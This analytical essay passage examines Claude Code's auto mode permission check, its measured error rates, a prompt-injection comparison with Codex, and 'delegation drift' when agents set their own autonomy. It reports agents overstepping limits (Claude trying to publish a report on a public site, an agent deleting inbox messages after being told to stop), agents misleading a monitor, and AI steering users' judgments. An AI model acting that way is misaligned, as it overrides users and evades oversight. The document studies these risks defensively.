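Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the mode as a safer alternative to switching off all permission checks, and advised people to use it in isolated environments. Anthropic released the preview on 24 March 2026, first on its Team plan. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026), an administrator had to approve the mode before anyone could use it. A developer then had to enable and select it. The mode reached the Pro plan in May, as Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026) announced, and all Claude Code users could choose it from 10 July.

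On 14 August Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It stayed optional for Enterprise customers and for people who use Claude through a cloud provider, to give administrators time to review the change. That period ended on 28 September, when, according to Anthropic's changelog, auto mode became the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code.

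Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists only a few remaining exceptions as of November 2026. Organizations with a special configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, still start in Manual mode. Runs that a script launches with nobody there to answer also start in Manual mode, and Claude Code refuses any action that would need approval in those runs unless the developer has arranged for it in advance. Administrators can also choose another starting mode or turn auto mode off.

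On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before making the same change for them, but gave no date. An Enterprise customer that has not changed its settings therefore gets auto mode in Claude Code, while its other apps are due to switch only after that email.

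The evidence Anthropic published in August covers only Claude Code and may not carry over to the other apps. Programmers usually keep a project's history, so they can undo a bad edit, but Ana can't take back an email. The October notice also doesn't specify which actions the check will apply to in those apps, or whether sending email is one of them.

### How the check decides

Claude Code first applies the user's own rules. A "deny" rule blocks an action, an "ask" rule prompts the user, and a narrow "allow" rule lets the action run immediately. The agent may also read files and edit those in the project folder, mostly without review. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a second model that replaces the human approver. This model was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and normally Claude Sonnet 5 by November.

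This second model judges whether the user authorized the action. It receives the user's messages, the agent's past and proposed actions, and the project's standing instructions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions. Anthropic removed the explanations because an agent could use them to mislead the model into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed implicitly. Removing the results keeps hostile text in files or web pages from reaching the model.

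Anthropic's engineers also tested the check with other inputs. It caught less overreach when they included the agent's messages and the results. When they withheld both of these and the user's messages, it missed the least overreach but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

On paper, the check has a strict standard for authorization. Anything the agent decides to do on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up my branches" (parallel versions of the code) doesn't permit deleting a whole batch, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an instruction. To clear a block under the current rules, the user has to name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. Her approval covers only that one action unless she makes it a standing approval. She can't override a few prohibitions, such as the one on sending confidential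 data outside.

Most actions pass through a fast first stage, which answers yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reviews the action again with longer reasoning. If the second stage also flags it, Claude is given the reason and usually tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to permission prompts.

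Unlike Horvitz's rule, which includes the option to ask the user, this check can only allow or block an action. It mostly leaves the agent it is checking to decide when to ask. Auto mode also encourages Claude not to stop for clarifying questions unless the user's request depends on them. So someone who starts in auto mode hands over some of the direction of the work, as well as the final say on most actions.

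### How often it errs

Anthropic's March post measured needless blocks on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, and misses on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee authorized. Those 52 cases were collected because the employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later.

| | Benign actions blocked | Overreaching actions let through |
|---|---|---|
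| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The 17% figure comes from about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only overreach that somebody noticed, and unnoticed cases may be harder to catch. The figure describes the check as it was in March, with an older model and different rules.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check recognized the danger but misjudged consent, treating something the user had actually said or approved as covering more than it did. For instance, a user had asked Claude to tidy up a proposed code change but hadn't mentioned overwriting the project's history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action once. An email agent would make the same mistake if it treated Ana's approval of one reply to her landlord as approval of the next. Anthropic tried rewording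 the check's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Adding the second stage also involves a judgment about how bad each error is. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 in 10,000 actions overreach. The second stage avoids about 810 needless blocks and lets through about one more overreaching action. This is worthwhile only if one overreach is less than roughly 780 times as bad as one needless block. If 100 in 10,000 actions overreach, the limit falls to about 77 times.

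A needless block usually causes little disruption because Claude tries something else, so the default balance may suit most users. It is less suitable for someone who works on a hospital's live database. Users can add stricter rules, but Anthropic sets the balance they start from.

Results differed considerably on artificial tests. The check missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it against artificial attacks before the August change, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the check. Neither set resembles ordinary use, so the 52 real cases, though few, are a better guide to how the check handles a well-meaning agent that does too much.

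### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, when auto mode was still opt-in. It used sessions that its safety system had flagged, only from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model rated how severe any harm in each session was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A 7 meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a live database.

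Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The share was higher with manual approval at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

This is better evidence than the study with paid testers, since people were doing their own work and had something to lose. But users chose their own mode, so those who turned auto mode on may have been more experienced or may have reserved it for safer tasks.

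The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety system flags. If it flagged 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions and 100 of every 10,000 manual ones, there would be about seven harmful auto mode sessions and six harmful manual ones. The two modes would have equal rates of harm if the system flagged auto mode sessions about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic's post doesn't include the flagging rates. But auto mode sessions tend to run longer, which gives each of them more chances to go wrong, so a comparison per action might favor auto mode more strongly. The gap is large enough that auto mode is probably no worse than manual approval as most people practice it, but we can't tell from the data how much better it is.

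### What happened to earlier choices

People who had set a different default kept it, though Claude Code asked many of them once whether they wanted to switch to auto mode. Defaults that an administrator had fixed for a team didn't change either. People who had never set a default got a notice with a link, and their next sessions started in auto mode.

Anthropic did override one kind of earlier choice. Auto mode suspends the very broad allow rules that many users had written, because those rules would let the commands that can do the most damage skip the check. The rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user leaves auto mode. Narrow allow rules still work, as do rules that make Claude Code ask or refuse.

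The new default therefore reduced what the agent could do unchecked for users with very broad rules, and increased it for users who had been answering prompts. So a rising share of people in auto mode doesn't by itself mean that the company has given the agent more freedom overall.

### Whether auto mode counts as a self-set default

Anthropic's choice of starting mode isn't a self-set default, since the company picked one mode for everybody.

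In auto mode, though, a model from the same maker decides whether each action can go ahead without the person. This resembles having a separate model from the agent's maker set Ana's delegation level, except that each decision covers one action instead of setting a lasting level. The check also estimates only whether the user authorized an action, which is narrower than predicting her wishes. People can authorize an action and still want to see it first, like the student who told an agent to send an email and then wished for a safeguard before the last step. A user in auto mode gets that safeguard only if she writes an "ask" rule.

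Claude Code comes closer to setting a personalized default for its own role with a command described in Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*. The command has Claude Code draft a user's trust settings, such as which code repositories, storage locations and web domains the check should treat as hers. Claude Code reads the project's files and existing permission settings, and the names of hosts and commands from recent sessions, but not her messages. It may also propose new rules on what to allow or block. She accepts or discards the whole draft, but can edit single entries afterwards.

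The user formally decides, since nothing changes until she accepts the draft. But someone who accepts a long technical draft in one step has probably not weighed each entry, and the entries determine which actions the check will later allow. If she has no trust settings yet, Claude Code also offers to write such a draft after the check has blocked several actions. Actions the check wrongly allowed can't trigger a similar offer, because nothing marks them as mistakes.

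### The dispute over the default

Anthropic argues that careful manual review had already mostly disappeared, because users approved nearly every prompt and many had loosened or switched off the checks. If so, auto mode replaces a person who has stopped reading, and its checks don't become less careful after 50 prompts. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because prompts were leading its engineers to bypass the checks altogether. Auto mode has blocked something in about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May.

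Anthropic also describes incidents inside the company. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the check stopped it.

The case for auto mode also rests on productivity. Among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted it, its users completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). Some of the difference may come from the sort of people who chose the mode. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, wrote that he and his team had used auto mode exclusively for many months, according to Mint's *Anthropic turns Claude Code’s auto mode on by default*. That shows confidence in the product, but the people who built the check know its weak points far better than a new subscriber does.

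Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, objects to the default but not to the mode itself. He had moved all his work to auto mode in June, knowing what it did and accepting the blame if it went wrong. He points out that a default also applies to people who never thought about it. Anthropic would presumably reply that those people weren't thinking about the approval prompts either, but that answers the worry about safety better than the one about consent. The company asked people who had set another default whether they wanted to switch, so it could have asked everyone else too, which would have made auto mode an active choice.

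Willison (2026) raised a more technical objection in *Auto mode for Claude Code* when the preview came out. He doubts that AI can protect an agent against hostile instructions, because a model doesn't always give the same answer to the same case. He would rather run agents by default in a sandbox, which sets fixed limits on files and network connections, so a user can know in advance what the agent cannot reach.

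Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but laborious, since someone has to configure each new capability and tasks that need the network often break. A sandbox also doesn't stop unwanted actions inside its limits, such as deleting a file the user still needs. Sandboxing and the automated check protect against different things and work together, so Willison's objection is mainly a reason not to rely on the check alone.

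The most important point against a single default is that it can fit the average user and still make careful users less safe. Anthropic concedes this in the March post, where it calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Anthropic could try to protect careful users by starting people who often reject prompts in Manual mode. That would fit them better, but it would be a self-set default in the full sense.

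### Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, compared auto mode with Auto-review, a permission mode in OpenAI's programming agent Codex. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each to measure resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content the agent reads so that the agent follows them instead of the user's.

| Model and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
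|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| Recent Claude models, all checks off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Full Access | 19.03% |

Anthropic's headline comparison of 0% against 5.83% is weak evidence of which company's check is better. The Claude models resisted almost every attack without a check, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Auto-review had many more attacks to stop, and the attack success rate with it was about 70% lower than in Full Access mode. Most of the gap between the products in this test seems to come from the underlying models.

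The results have other limitations. The testers used their own browser connection instead of each company's, which left out some of the safeguards in the real products. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. The attacks had been developed against an older Claude model, so no tested model had an obvious advantage from having faced them before.

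The test also covered a different problem from the 17% of overreaching actions that auto mode let through. In those cases nobody was attacking the agent, and the check had to determine how much the user's own words authorized. Anthropic's post doesn't describe how Auto-review determines what a user has authorized or how often it gets that wrong, so the test can't show whether OpenAI's check also interprets consent too broadly.

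## Whether self-set defaults drift toward more delegation

When Claude Code's check misreads a user's consent, the agent gets slightly more freedom than the user intended for one action. An agent that sets its own default could make that extra freedom permanent, because it would also use the misread approval as evidence for its next setting. Whether its delegation level then keeps rising depends on which errors somebody corrects.

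### Drift and justified trust

If Ana's agent does more without asking after a year than it did in its first week, that may be what she wants. Delegation drift is a rise in the delegation level that is not explained by the person's informed wishes or by the agent becoming more reliable.

Reliability is the easier of the two to quantify. Ana's weights are 3 units for a question and 30 for an unwanted message. If an agent gets 15% of its replies wrong, sending them without asking loses her an average of 4.5 units per message, so it should ask. If its error rate falls to 5%, the loss falls to 1.5 units and it should stop asking. The higher level of delegation is then justified even if Ana never thought about it.

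Her wishes can change as well. On the first day she may lose another 2 units whenever a message goes out without her approval, however good it is. That brings the loss at a 5% error rate to 3.5, so the agent should still ask. If she has read 300 replies by the summer and no longer minds, she stops losing the extra 2 units and the agent no longer has a reason to ask. Her new wish is informed, since she knows roughly how often the agent makes mistakes.

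All of this looks the same as drift in a company's usage statistics, which record only that the level went up. To tell the cases apart, someone would also have to measure the agent's error rate and find out what Ana would want if she knew it. A level can also be too high without drift if it started too high and stayed there.

### What an agent misses once it stops asking

Ana's agent begins by treating every approval rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After *s* approvals and *f* refusals, it uses the rule of succession to estimate the chance of another approval as (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2). It stops asking once this estimate is at least 0.9, so eight approvals with no refusals are enough.

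A user who would approve 85% of the replies is below the threshold, so the agent should keep asking her. But she will approve the first eight in a row 27% of the time (0.85⁸ ≈ 0.27). A user who approves 97% of prompts, as Claude Code users did in August, will approve the first eight 78% of the time, whether she reads them or clicks by reflex.

A refusal postpones the end of the questions without ruling it out. The agent in effect keeps a score that goes up by 1 with each approval and down by 9 with each refusal, and it stops asking when the score reaches 8. A person who refuses once therefore needs 17 approvals, and a person who refuses twice needs 26. Over a long record the 85% approver's score tends to fall, but a lucky run at any point is enough to end the questions for good. Her chance of ever having such a run is about 45%. (The chance *r* that the score ever rises one point above its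 present level satisfies *r* = 0.85 + 0.15*r*¹⁰, which gives *r* ≈ 0.906, and she needs eight such rises.)

The table covers 100 people who would approve 85% of the replies and 100 who would sincerely approve 97%. The agent should keep asking everyone in the first group for approval and stop asking anyone in the second.

| Prompts so far | 85% group: no longer asked | 97% group: no longer asked | Total (should be 100) |
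|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 27 | 78 | 105 |
| 18 | 35 | 93 | 128 |
| No limit | 45 | 100 | 145 |

After eight prompts the total is almost right, although 49 people have the wrong setting. The agent is still asking 22 of them, all in the second group, and their answers eventually show that it can stop. People in that group need only about 11 prompts on average. The other 27, in the first group, get no more prompts, so the agent never records what they would have refused, and 18 others join them later. Eventually the only errors left are those toward sending, which have grown from 27 people to 45.

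This can happen even if the agent is unbiased. If approval rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, people who gave eight approvals in a row would approve 90% of replies on average, as the agent estimates. But 39% of them would have a rate below 90%, and the agent has stopped collecting the answers that would identify them. An outside predictor using the same rule would make the same mistake, but with a self-set default, the system that decides when it has enough evidence to stop asking also gains authority by stopping.

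After that, only interruptions and complaints can correct the error, and their effect depends on how the agent treats silence. If it ignores silence, one complaint lowers the estimate from 0.9 to 9/11, about 0.82, and it starts asking again. If it counts every message that Ana doesn't object to as an approval, nine such messages offset one complaint. A user who approves of 85% of messages gets 15 unwanted ones in every 100. If she objects to three of them, spread evenly, the agent's estimate climbs to 96% while the true rate stays at 85%. To bring the estimate down over time, she would have to notice and object to more than ten of the 15.

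A careful maker could avoid much of this drift by not counting silence as approval, or by asking again about a random sample of messages. The calculation also assumes that an agent applies one fixed rule and the person's approval rate never changes. Claude Code's "don't ask again" differs because the user ends the questions herself, though she too then stops seeing actions she might have refused.

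### Wishes that the agent can change

Ana's approval rate may change, possibly because of the agent itself. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this kind of case. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that acts step by step. Each action moves the system from one state to another, a reward function scores each move, and the system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

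The new model, called a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, adds a "cognitive state" for the person, written θ, which covers everything that affects how she rates what happens, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move her from one θ to another. The same action can therefore score badly before the change and well after it. The team calls a model of this kind normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

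In their main example, an AI system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first exposure at −100. But that exposure turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. A system that maximizes the total of Bob's scores, each counted as he gives it, will make him a believer whenever it plans at least three steps ahead. The system treats his changing mind as another part of the environment that affects the total, so this requires no hostility or lying.

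A similar calculation, with invented numbers, works for Ana's delegation level. A week in which her agent asks before every send is worth 0 to her. When it starts sending without asking, each of the first three weeks is worth −4 because she minds not being consulted. After that she no longer minds, and the time she saves makes each week worth +1.

| Who rates the year | Total for sending unasked | Better than asking? |
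|---|---|---|
| Ana as she is in each week | 3 × (−4) + 49 × 1 = 37 | Yes |
| Ana as she was on the first day | 52 × (−4) = −208 | No |
| Ana as she is on the last day | 52 × 1 = 52 | Yes |

On the first line, sending unasked overtakes asking only in the sixteenth week. An agent that planned two months ahead would keep asking, while one that planned a year ahead would send unasked despite the three bad weeks. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for a person with two possible reward functions and a change that can't be undone. A system that maximizes the ratings she gives at the time, and plans far enough ahead, will bring about the change if those ratings would be higher on average after it than they could be without it.

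Shorter planning isn't a reliable protection, because some influence is rewarded immediately and does its damage later. The paper's example is clickbait, which gets a click today but loses the reader's trust in the site. An agent that considered only the present might skip a question on a busy morning, which Ana would welcome, and miss the harm from a bad message two weeks later.

### The earlier or the later self

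The table doesn't show which of Ana's judgments should count. Carroll and colleagues show that using someone's initial preferences as the standard can lock them in, even though the agent can't have altered those preferences. If Bob is already a believer when the system learns his preferences and later loses interest, the system will try to turn him back into a believer. Similarly, if Ana signs up in an enthusiastic mood and chooses "send unasked", an agent that kept optimizing for that choice would talk her out of becoming more careful. Relearning her wishes every month might not help either, because someone whose preferences have settled will state the same ones again.

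People can also be wrong about how they would feel if they got what they first wanted. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet but he would hate a poet's life. An assistant that followed that ambition would urge him into a life that made him unhappy and keep him there. Similarly, a person could want to hand over all her mail and then find that she had lost touch with her friends.

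The last-day standard has the opposite fault because it lets the system change the person into someone who will approve of the result. The team warns that it leaves the system even freer to do this than ratings given along the way do. They compare it to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people judge a reply after reading it. Such a chatbot can score well by flattering people or hiding information.

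Another possibility is to use the wishes a person would have developed if the system had done nothing. This is hard to apply because nobody observes those wishes, and Ana would hardly have developed wishes about an email agent without having one. A more practical comparison for delegation levels might be a similar person whose agent always asks before acting.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards, and each either rewards influence that people may not want or rules out too much. Their most cautious proposal allows a policy only if every version of the person would prefer it to inaction. They concede that often only inaction passes this test. The cautious option gives up less when the choice is a delegation level. Under an adapted rule, the agent could go beyond asking only if both the first-day and the later Ana preferred it. It would then ask her every time, at 3 units per question,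 but she would still have an agent that writes her mail.

But such a rule would also block changes for the better, which can't be identified from the mathematics. The paper points out that influence in the same model can look sinister or helpful depending on the story attached to it. In Ana's case, the numbers would be the same whether she had spent the three weeks checking replies and found them good, which would be justified trust, or had merely got tired of objecting, which would be drift. Telling these apart requires a record of what she learned in those weeks.

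These are toy examples meant to prove that each standard can fail, and the team assumes that the system knows people's preferences and how they will change. An email agent would have to estimate both. The model therefore doesn't show how much a real agent influences people's choices.

### Analysts who followed a coin flip

An experiment published in October 2026 measured this influence, but on a different kind of choice. In *Who's Aligned to Whom*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, a data set to analyse with an AI agent. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic and the third was in its fellows program. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the analysts spent about an hour with Claude Code and the model Claude Opus 4.8, estimating how an advice program had affected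 the farms in a fictional cooperative. They then had to recommend expanding or ending the program.

During their work, the analysts made four decisions about method, each with two defensible answers, such as how to measure productivity and whether to calculate the effect for all the farms or only for those that had enrolled. For each decision, a coin flip determined which answer the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for that answer without distorting the data, and to give way if the data clearly contradicted its position. The analysts didn't know about the coin flip.

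The analysts chose the agent's answer 86% of the time, when 50% would be expected if it had no influence. Some had expressed a preference before the agent argued for its own. Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, reports that these analysts changed their answer in 60% of cases when the agent favoured the other answer, and in 6% when it agreed with them.

Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed the agent closely were about as confident as the others.

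The agent's leaning had less effect on the final recommendation. When the agent leaned toward expanding the program, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it leaned the other way, a difference that could be chance (*p* = 0.069). The recommendation depended more on the numbers and on a threshold for the program's effectiveness, so analysts could check the agent's advice against them. But the numbers depended on the earlier choices of method. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leanings on those choices alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

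The experiment tested which methods analysts chose, not how much they let the agent do unasked. The analysts also had no obvious reason to resist the agent's suggestions. When two methods are equally defensible, accepting the suggested one saves time and has little downside, so the 86% doesn't necessarily reflect bad decisions. Ana probably cares more about who gets the last word with her landlord than an analyst cares about a measure of farm productivity. The team deliberately strengthened the agent's leanings to make the effect measurable, studied only one task and one model, and registered its analysis plan after 17 participants had started.

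Even so, the analysts' later answers are relevant to telling drift from trust. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the common assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter, and the analysts seem to have believed this about themselves. If Ana's agent had argued for "send unasked" and she had accepted, she might also report months later that the setting was her own idea, and give the agent's reasons for it. Her endorsement would be sincere, but it would not be independent evidence that the agent had understood her wishes correctly.

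The coin flip also makes the effect look less harmful than it might be in a product. In the experiment, the agent argued for one answer with half the analysts and for the other answer with the rest, so its influence had no overall direction. An agent biased toward more delegation would push every customer the same way.

### Habit, lost skill and company targets

After an agent stops asking first, people may get used to it and check its finished work less carefully, so fewer corrections reach it. This resembles the "approval fatigue" that Anthropic describes for permission prompts. Ana reads her sent folder every evening in the first week, finds nothing wrong, and by the spring hardly opens it. If she used to notice half of the unwanted messages and now notices a tenth, her objections fall from 7.5 to 1.5 per 100 messages, and an agent that learned from complaints would treat the drop as an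 improvement even though its error rate is still 15%.

Someone who has found no mistakes in 200 of an agent's replies can sensibly check fewer of them and spend the time on something else. But that record justifies less checking only for the same kinds of message and only while the agent performs as well as it did. Someone who has stopped checking won't notice if the messages or the agent's performance change.

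Delegating can also make it harder to take the work back. After a year of letting the agent answer her landlord, Ana may no longer know what it has promised him, so she can't judge its next reply without reading the old ones. For the 85% approver, sending unasked loses 1.5 units more per message than asking. If she changes the setting on the first day, she loses perhaps 3 units and recovers them after two messages. If catching up on a year of mail would lose her 60 units, she needs 40 messages to recover them, so she has less reason to switch back even though asking still loses less per message.

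Whether people lose the underlying skill is less certain. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, in which Claude rated how much the user seemed to know about the task. Sessions with novices ended in a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for the others. Knowledge of the subject therefore seems to help people rescue a failing task, and anyone who lost it by delegating would supervise the agent less well. But the study compared different users, so it can't show whether delegating reduces a person's knowledge.

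Company targets can raise delegation levels even if nobody at the company wants people to lose control. The Decoder reports that Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between the autonomy its models could handle and the autonomy they exercise, and that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and OpenAI make similar arguments. The gap may well be real, but a product team that treats it as unused capacity will count even unwanted rises in delegation as progress, as would a company guided by the index in *Avatar Intelligence*. Anthropic also says auto mode makes models built for long tasks more practical, because people can leave them running for hours.

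Routine product testing could make such a target cause drift. Suppose that every three months a company compares two thresholds for sending messages without asking, and keeps the one that leads to more finished tasks. The lower threshold nearly always wins, since fewer tasks wait for an answer. If each test lowers the threshold by 0.01, it falls from 0.90 to 0.82 in two years, although no one proposed 0.82. A message that Ana has an 82% chance of wanting would then be sent without asking her, at an expected loss of 5.4 units instead of the 3 for a question. To notice the drift, the company would have to measure unwanted messages as carefully as finished tasks.

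Carroll and colleagues give a general reason to worry about commercial pressure. The difficulties they describe arise even when a system's designers care only about the user's welfare, and real developers have economic incentives that often conflict with it.

### What usage data show

The best-known figures on delegation over time come from a study of Claude Code that Anthropic published in February 2026, when the product still asked for approval of each action by default. The share of sessions with full automatic approval, about 20% for new users, was over 40% among people with about 750 sessions behind them. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints Anthropic's text, also gives figures for interruptions, when a user stops the agent in the middle of its work. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in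 around 9%. (A turn is the work the agent does in response to one message from the user.)

The interruptions are the strongest sign that people keep paying attention as they delegate more, and each one gives an agent the kind of correction it no longer gets when prompts disappear. The Decoder is more skeptical, noting that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

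Whether experienced users intervene more than new ones depends on whether interruptions are counted per turn or per action. In Anthropic's later study of expertise, a prompt from a novice led to about five actions on average, and a prompt from an expert led to about 12. If new and experienced Claude Code users differed by the same amount, interruptions would fall from about 1 per 100 actions for new users to about 0.75 for experienced ones. This is only an illustration, because expertise in a task isn't the same as experience with Claude Code, but it shows that people can interrupt more often per turn while stopping a smaller share of the agent's actions.

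Several explanations fit the rise in automatic approval:

- Some users may have wanted a high delegation level from the start. Because the product began with manual approval, they needed time to find the setting and change it. Anthropic itself mentions this possibility.
- The agent may have earned more trust, or become better. Anthropic gives trust, more ambitious tasks and steady improvements to the product as likely reasons why the agent's unattended runs have grown longer, and these could also explain the approvals.
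- Experienced users may be better at giving instructions. In the expertise study, Claude took about 9% more actions per prompt for each step up a five-point scale of expertise, after the team adjusted for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model.
- They may have changed how they supervise, by watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong instead of approving each step.
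- Users who disliked the agent may have left, so that the experienced group contains mostly people who were happy to delegate.
- Users may have grown tired of the prompts or fallen into the habit of accepting what the agent did, without wanting it to have more authority.

Only the last of these would be drift, and it can occur together with all the others. The figures can't separate them because they show what people allowed, but not what they would have wanted or how often the agent was wrong. Comparing the same people over time would at least remove the effect of people leaving.

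People also seem to keep more control over planning than over execution. The expertise study estimates that users made about 70% of the planning decisions in a typical session, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do it. When Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per turn, twice as many as when the user made most of the execution decisions. This suggests that people who approve actions automatically don't usually hand over the direction of the work too. However, these estimates were made by Claude, and an average over seven months can't show whether users' share of the planning is shrinking.

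These users also raised the level themselves, and Claude Code didn't predict how much each of them wanted to delegate and start them there. The share of fully automatic sessions still doubled with experience, so the data is a useful baseline for self-set defaults. An agent that predicted well might only save people time in reaching a level they would have chosen anyway, but the learning example suggests that it would also take some people past that level, and they would be unlikely to return to it by themselves.

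### A direct test

Neither the usage data nor the analysts' experiment covered a self-set default over a long period. The evidence for drift comes from calculations, short experiments with related choices, and figures from a product in which users changed the setting. It shows that drift could happen, but not how common or large it would be.

A direct test could randomly assign new users of an email agent to two groups. In the first, the agent would raise its own delegation level based on what it learned. In the second, it would make the same predictions without showing them, and only the user could change the level. After six months, researchers would compare the groups' delegation levels and the agent's error rates. They would also show users in both groups a sample of the agent's work, including its mistakes, and ask them to choose a level with no default in place. If the first group had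 higher delegation levels, but error rates and the levels users chose when asked were the same in both groups, the difference would be drift.

The result would be harder to interpret if the first group had higher levels and also chose higher ones. Carroll and colleagues' argument applies here, since the agent might have created the preference it was now satisfying. The second group's preferences would help, because they would show roughly how people's views change when the agent doesn't set the level. The researchers would still have to decide whether the first group had learned something true about the agent or had just got used to it. They could, for example, test how accurately each group estimated the agent's error rate.

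### From one inbox to many

The worry about drift in one person's settings resembles a worry about society as a whole. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government through many small steps, without any AI system seizing power. They reason that these institutions serve human interests partly because they depend on human work and participation, and that this dependence weakens as AI systems take over more of both.

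Delegation drift could contribute to such a process, because each person would delegate slightly more than they meant to. It could also make the steps harder to reverse. If Ana's landlord, bank and colleagues all let agents answer within seconds, going back to approving each reply would put her at a disadvantage, even if the setting were easy to change.

But either problem can occur without the other. Ana could drift into an unsuitable setting in a society where people keep firm control of everything important. People could also lose influence without any drift, if each of them delegated only as much as the agent's reliability and their own informed wishes justified, but the combined effect was one that none of them had chosen. Better defaults for individuals would not prevent that, because no one's setting would be wrong.

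## Limiting and auditing the defaults an AI sets for itself

The maker of an email agent can limit how the agent changes its own delegation level and can audit the levels people end up with. Each limit takes some of users' time or makes the agent less convenient, and most of them still depend on people thinking about the choices they get.

### Limits on what the agent may change

Under one limit, the agent may narrow its role at any time, for example by going back to "ask before sending", but it needs a new choice from Ana to widen it. In the earlier learning example, the agent stopped prompting 27 of 100 people too soon because of a lucky run of approvals. Under this rule, it would first have to ask each of them whether to stop. People who would be happy to delegate more would face one extra decision and a short delay.

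The rule helps those 27 only if they think about the answer. In Yan's experiment, people who had written their own rules personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in their group. Feng and colleagues leave open how to stop an agent with its own aims from gradually persuading inattentive users to approve riskier actions. A request for more freedom should therefore look different from an ordinary prompt and show how many messages Ana has refused so far. The maker should also limit how often the agent may repeat the request.

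Unlimited tightening can backfire too. An agent that asks about every trivial reply may annoy Ana until she turns the prompts off. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, warns that needless confirmations could get users into the habit of confirming everything.

A second limit is an expiry date. The 2025 document requires a "shutdown timer" for every grant of autonomy. When the timer runs out, the assistant stops until the user confirms a new one. A milder version would return Ana's agent to "ask before sending" every three months unless she renews the wider setting.

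Suppose the agent sends ten messages a week, and users lose 10 units each time they carefully review the setting at a quarterly renewal. Someone for whom "send unasked" is the right setting loses 40 units a year to renewals. Without renewals, someone who would approve only 85% of the messages loses 1.5 units more per message than if the agent asked, or 780 a year. If she switches back at the first renewal, she loses 195 units in the first 13 weeks and 10 for the decision, so renewal saves her 575 that year. Quarterly renewal is worthwhile overall if more than about 6.5% of the people on "send unasked" have the wrong setting. People who renew without thinking would raise that figure, but people who ignore the reminder go back to being asked.

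An expiry date also has to work as described. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which tested commercial agents, found that a permission to delete files in Anthropic's Claude Cowork lasted longer than users would expect. A warning suggested that starting a new task would end the permission, but the old task still had it when the user restarted that task.

Ana could also set a limit in advance, such as "never write to my landlord without asking". Where the limit is stored affects whether it holds. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox and carried on when she told it to stop. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a written "deny" rule blocks an action before the model that checks the agent's actions sees it, and nothing the user says later overrides the rule.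 A limit that the user only mentions in conversation can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space.

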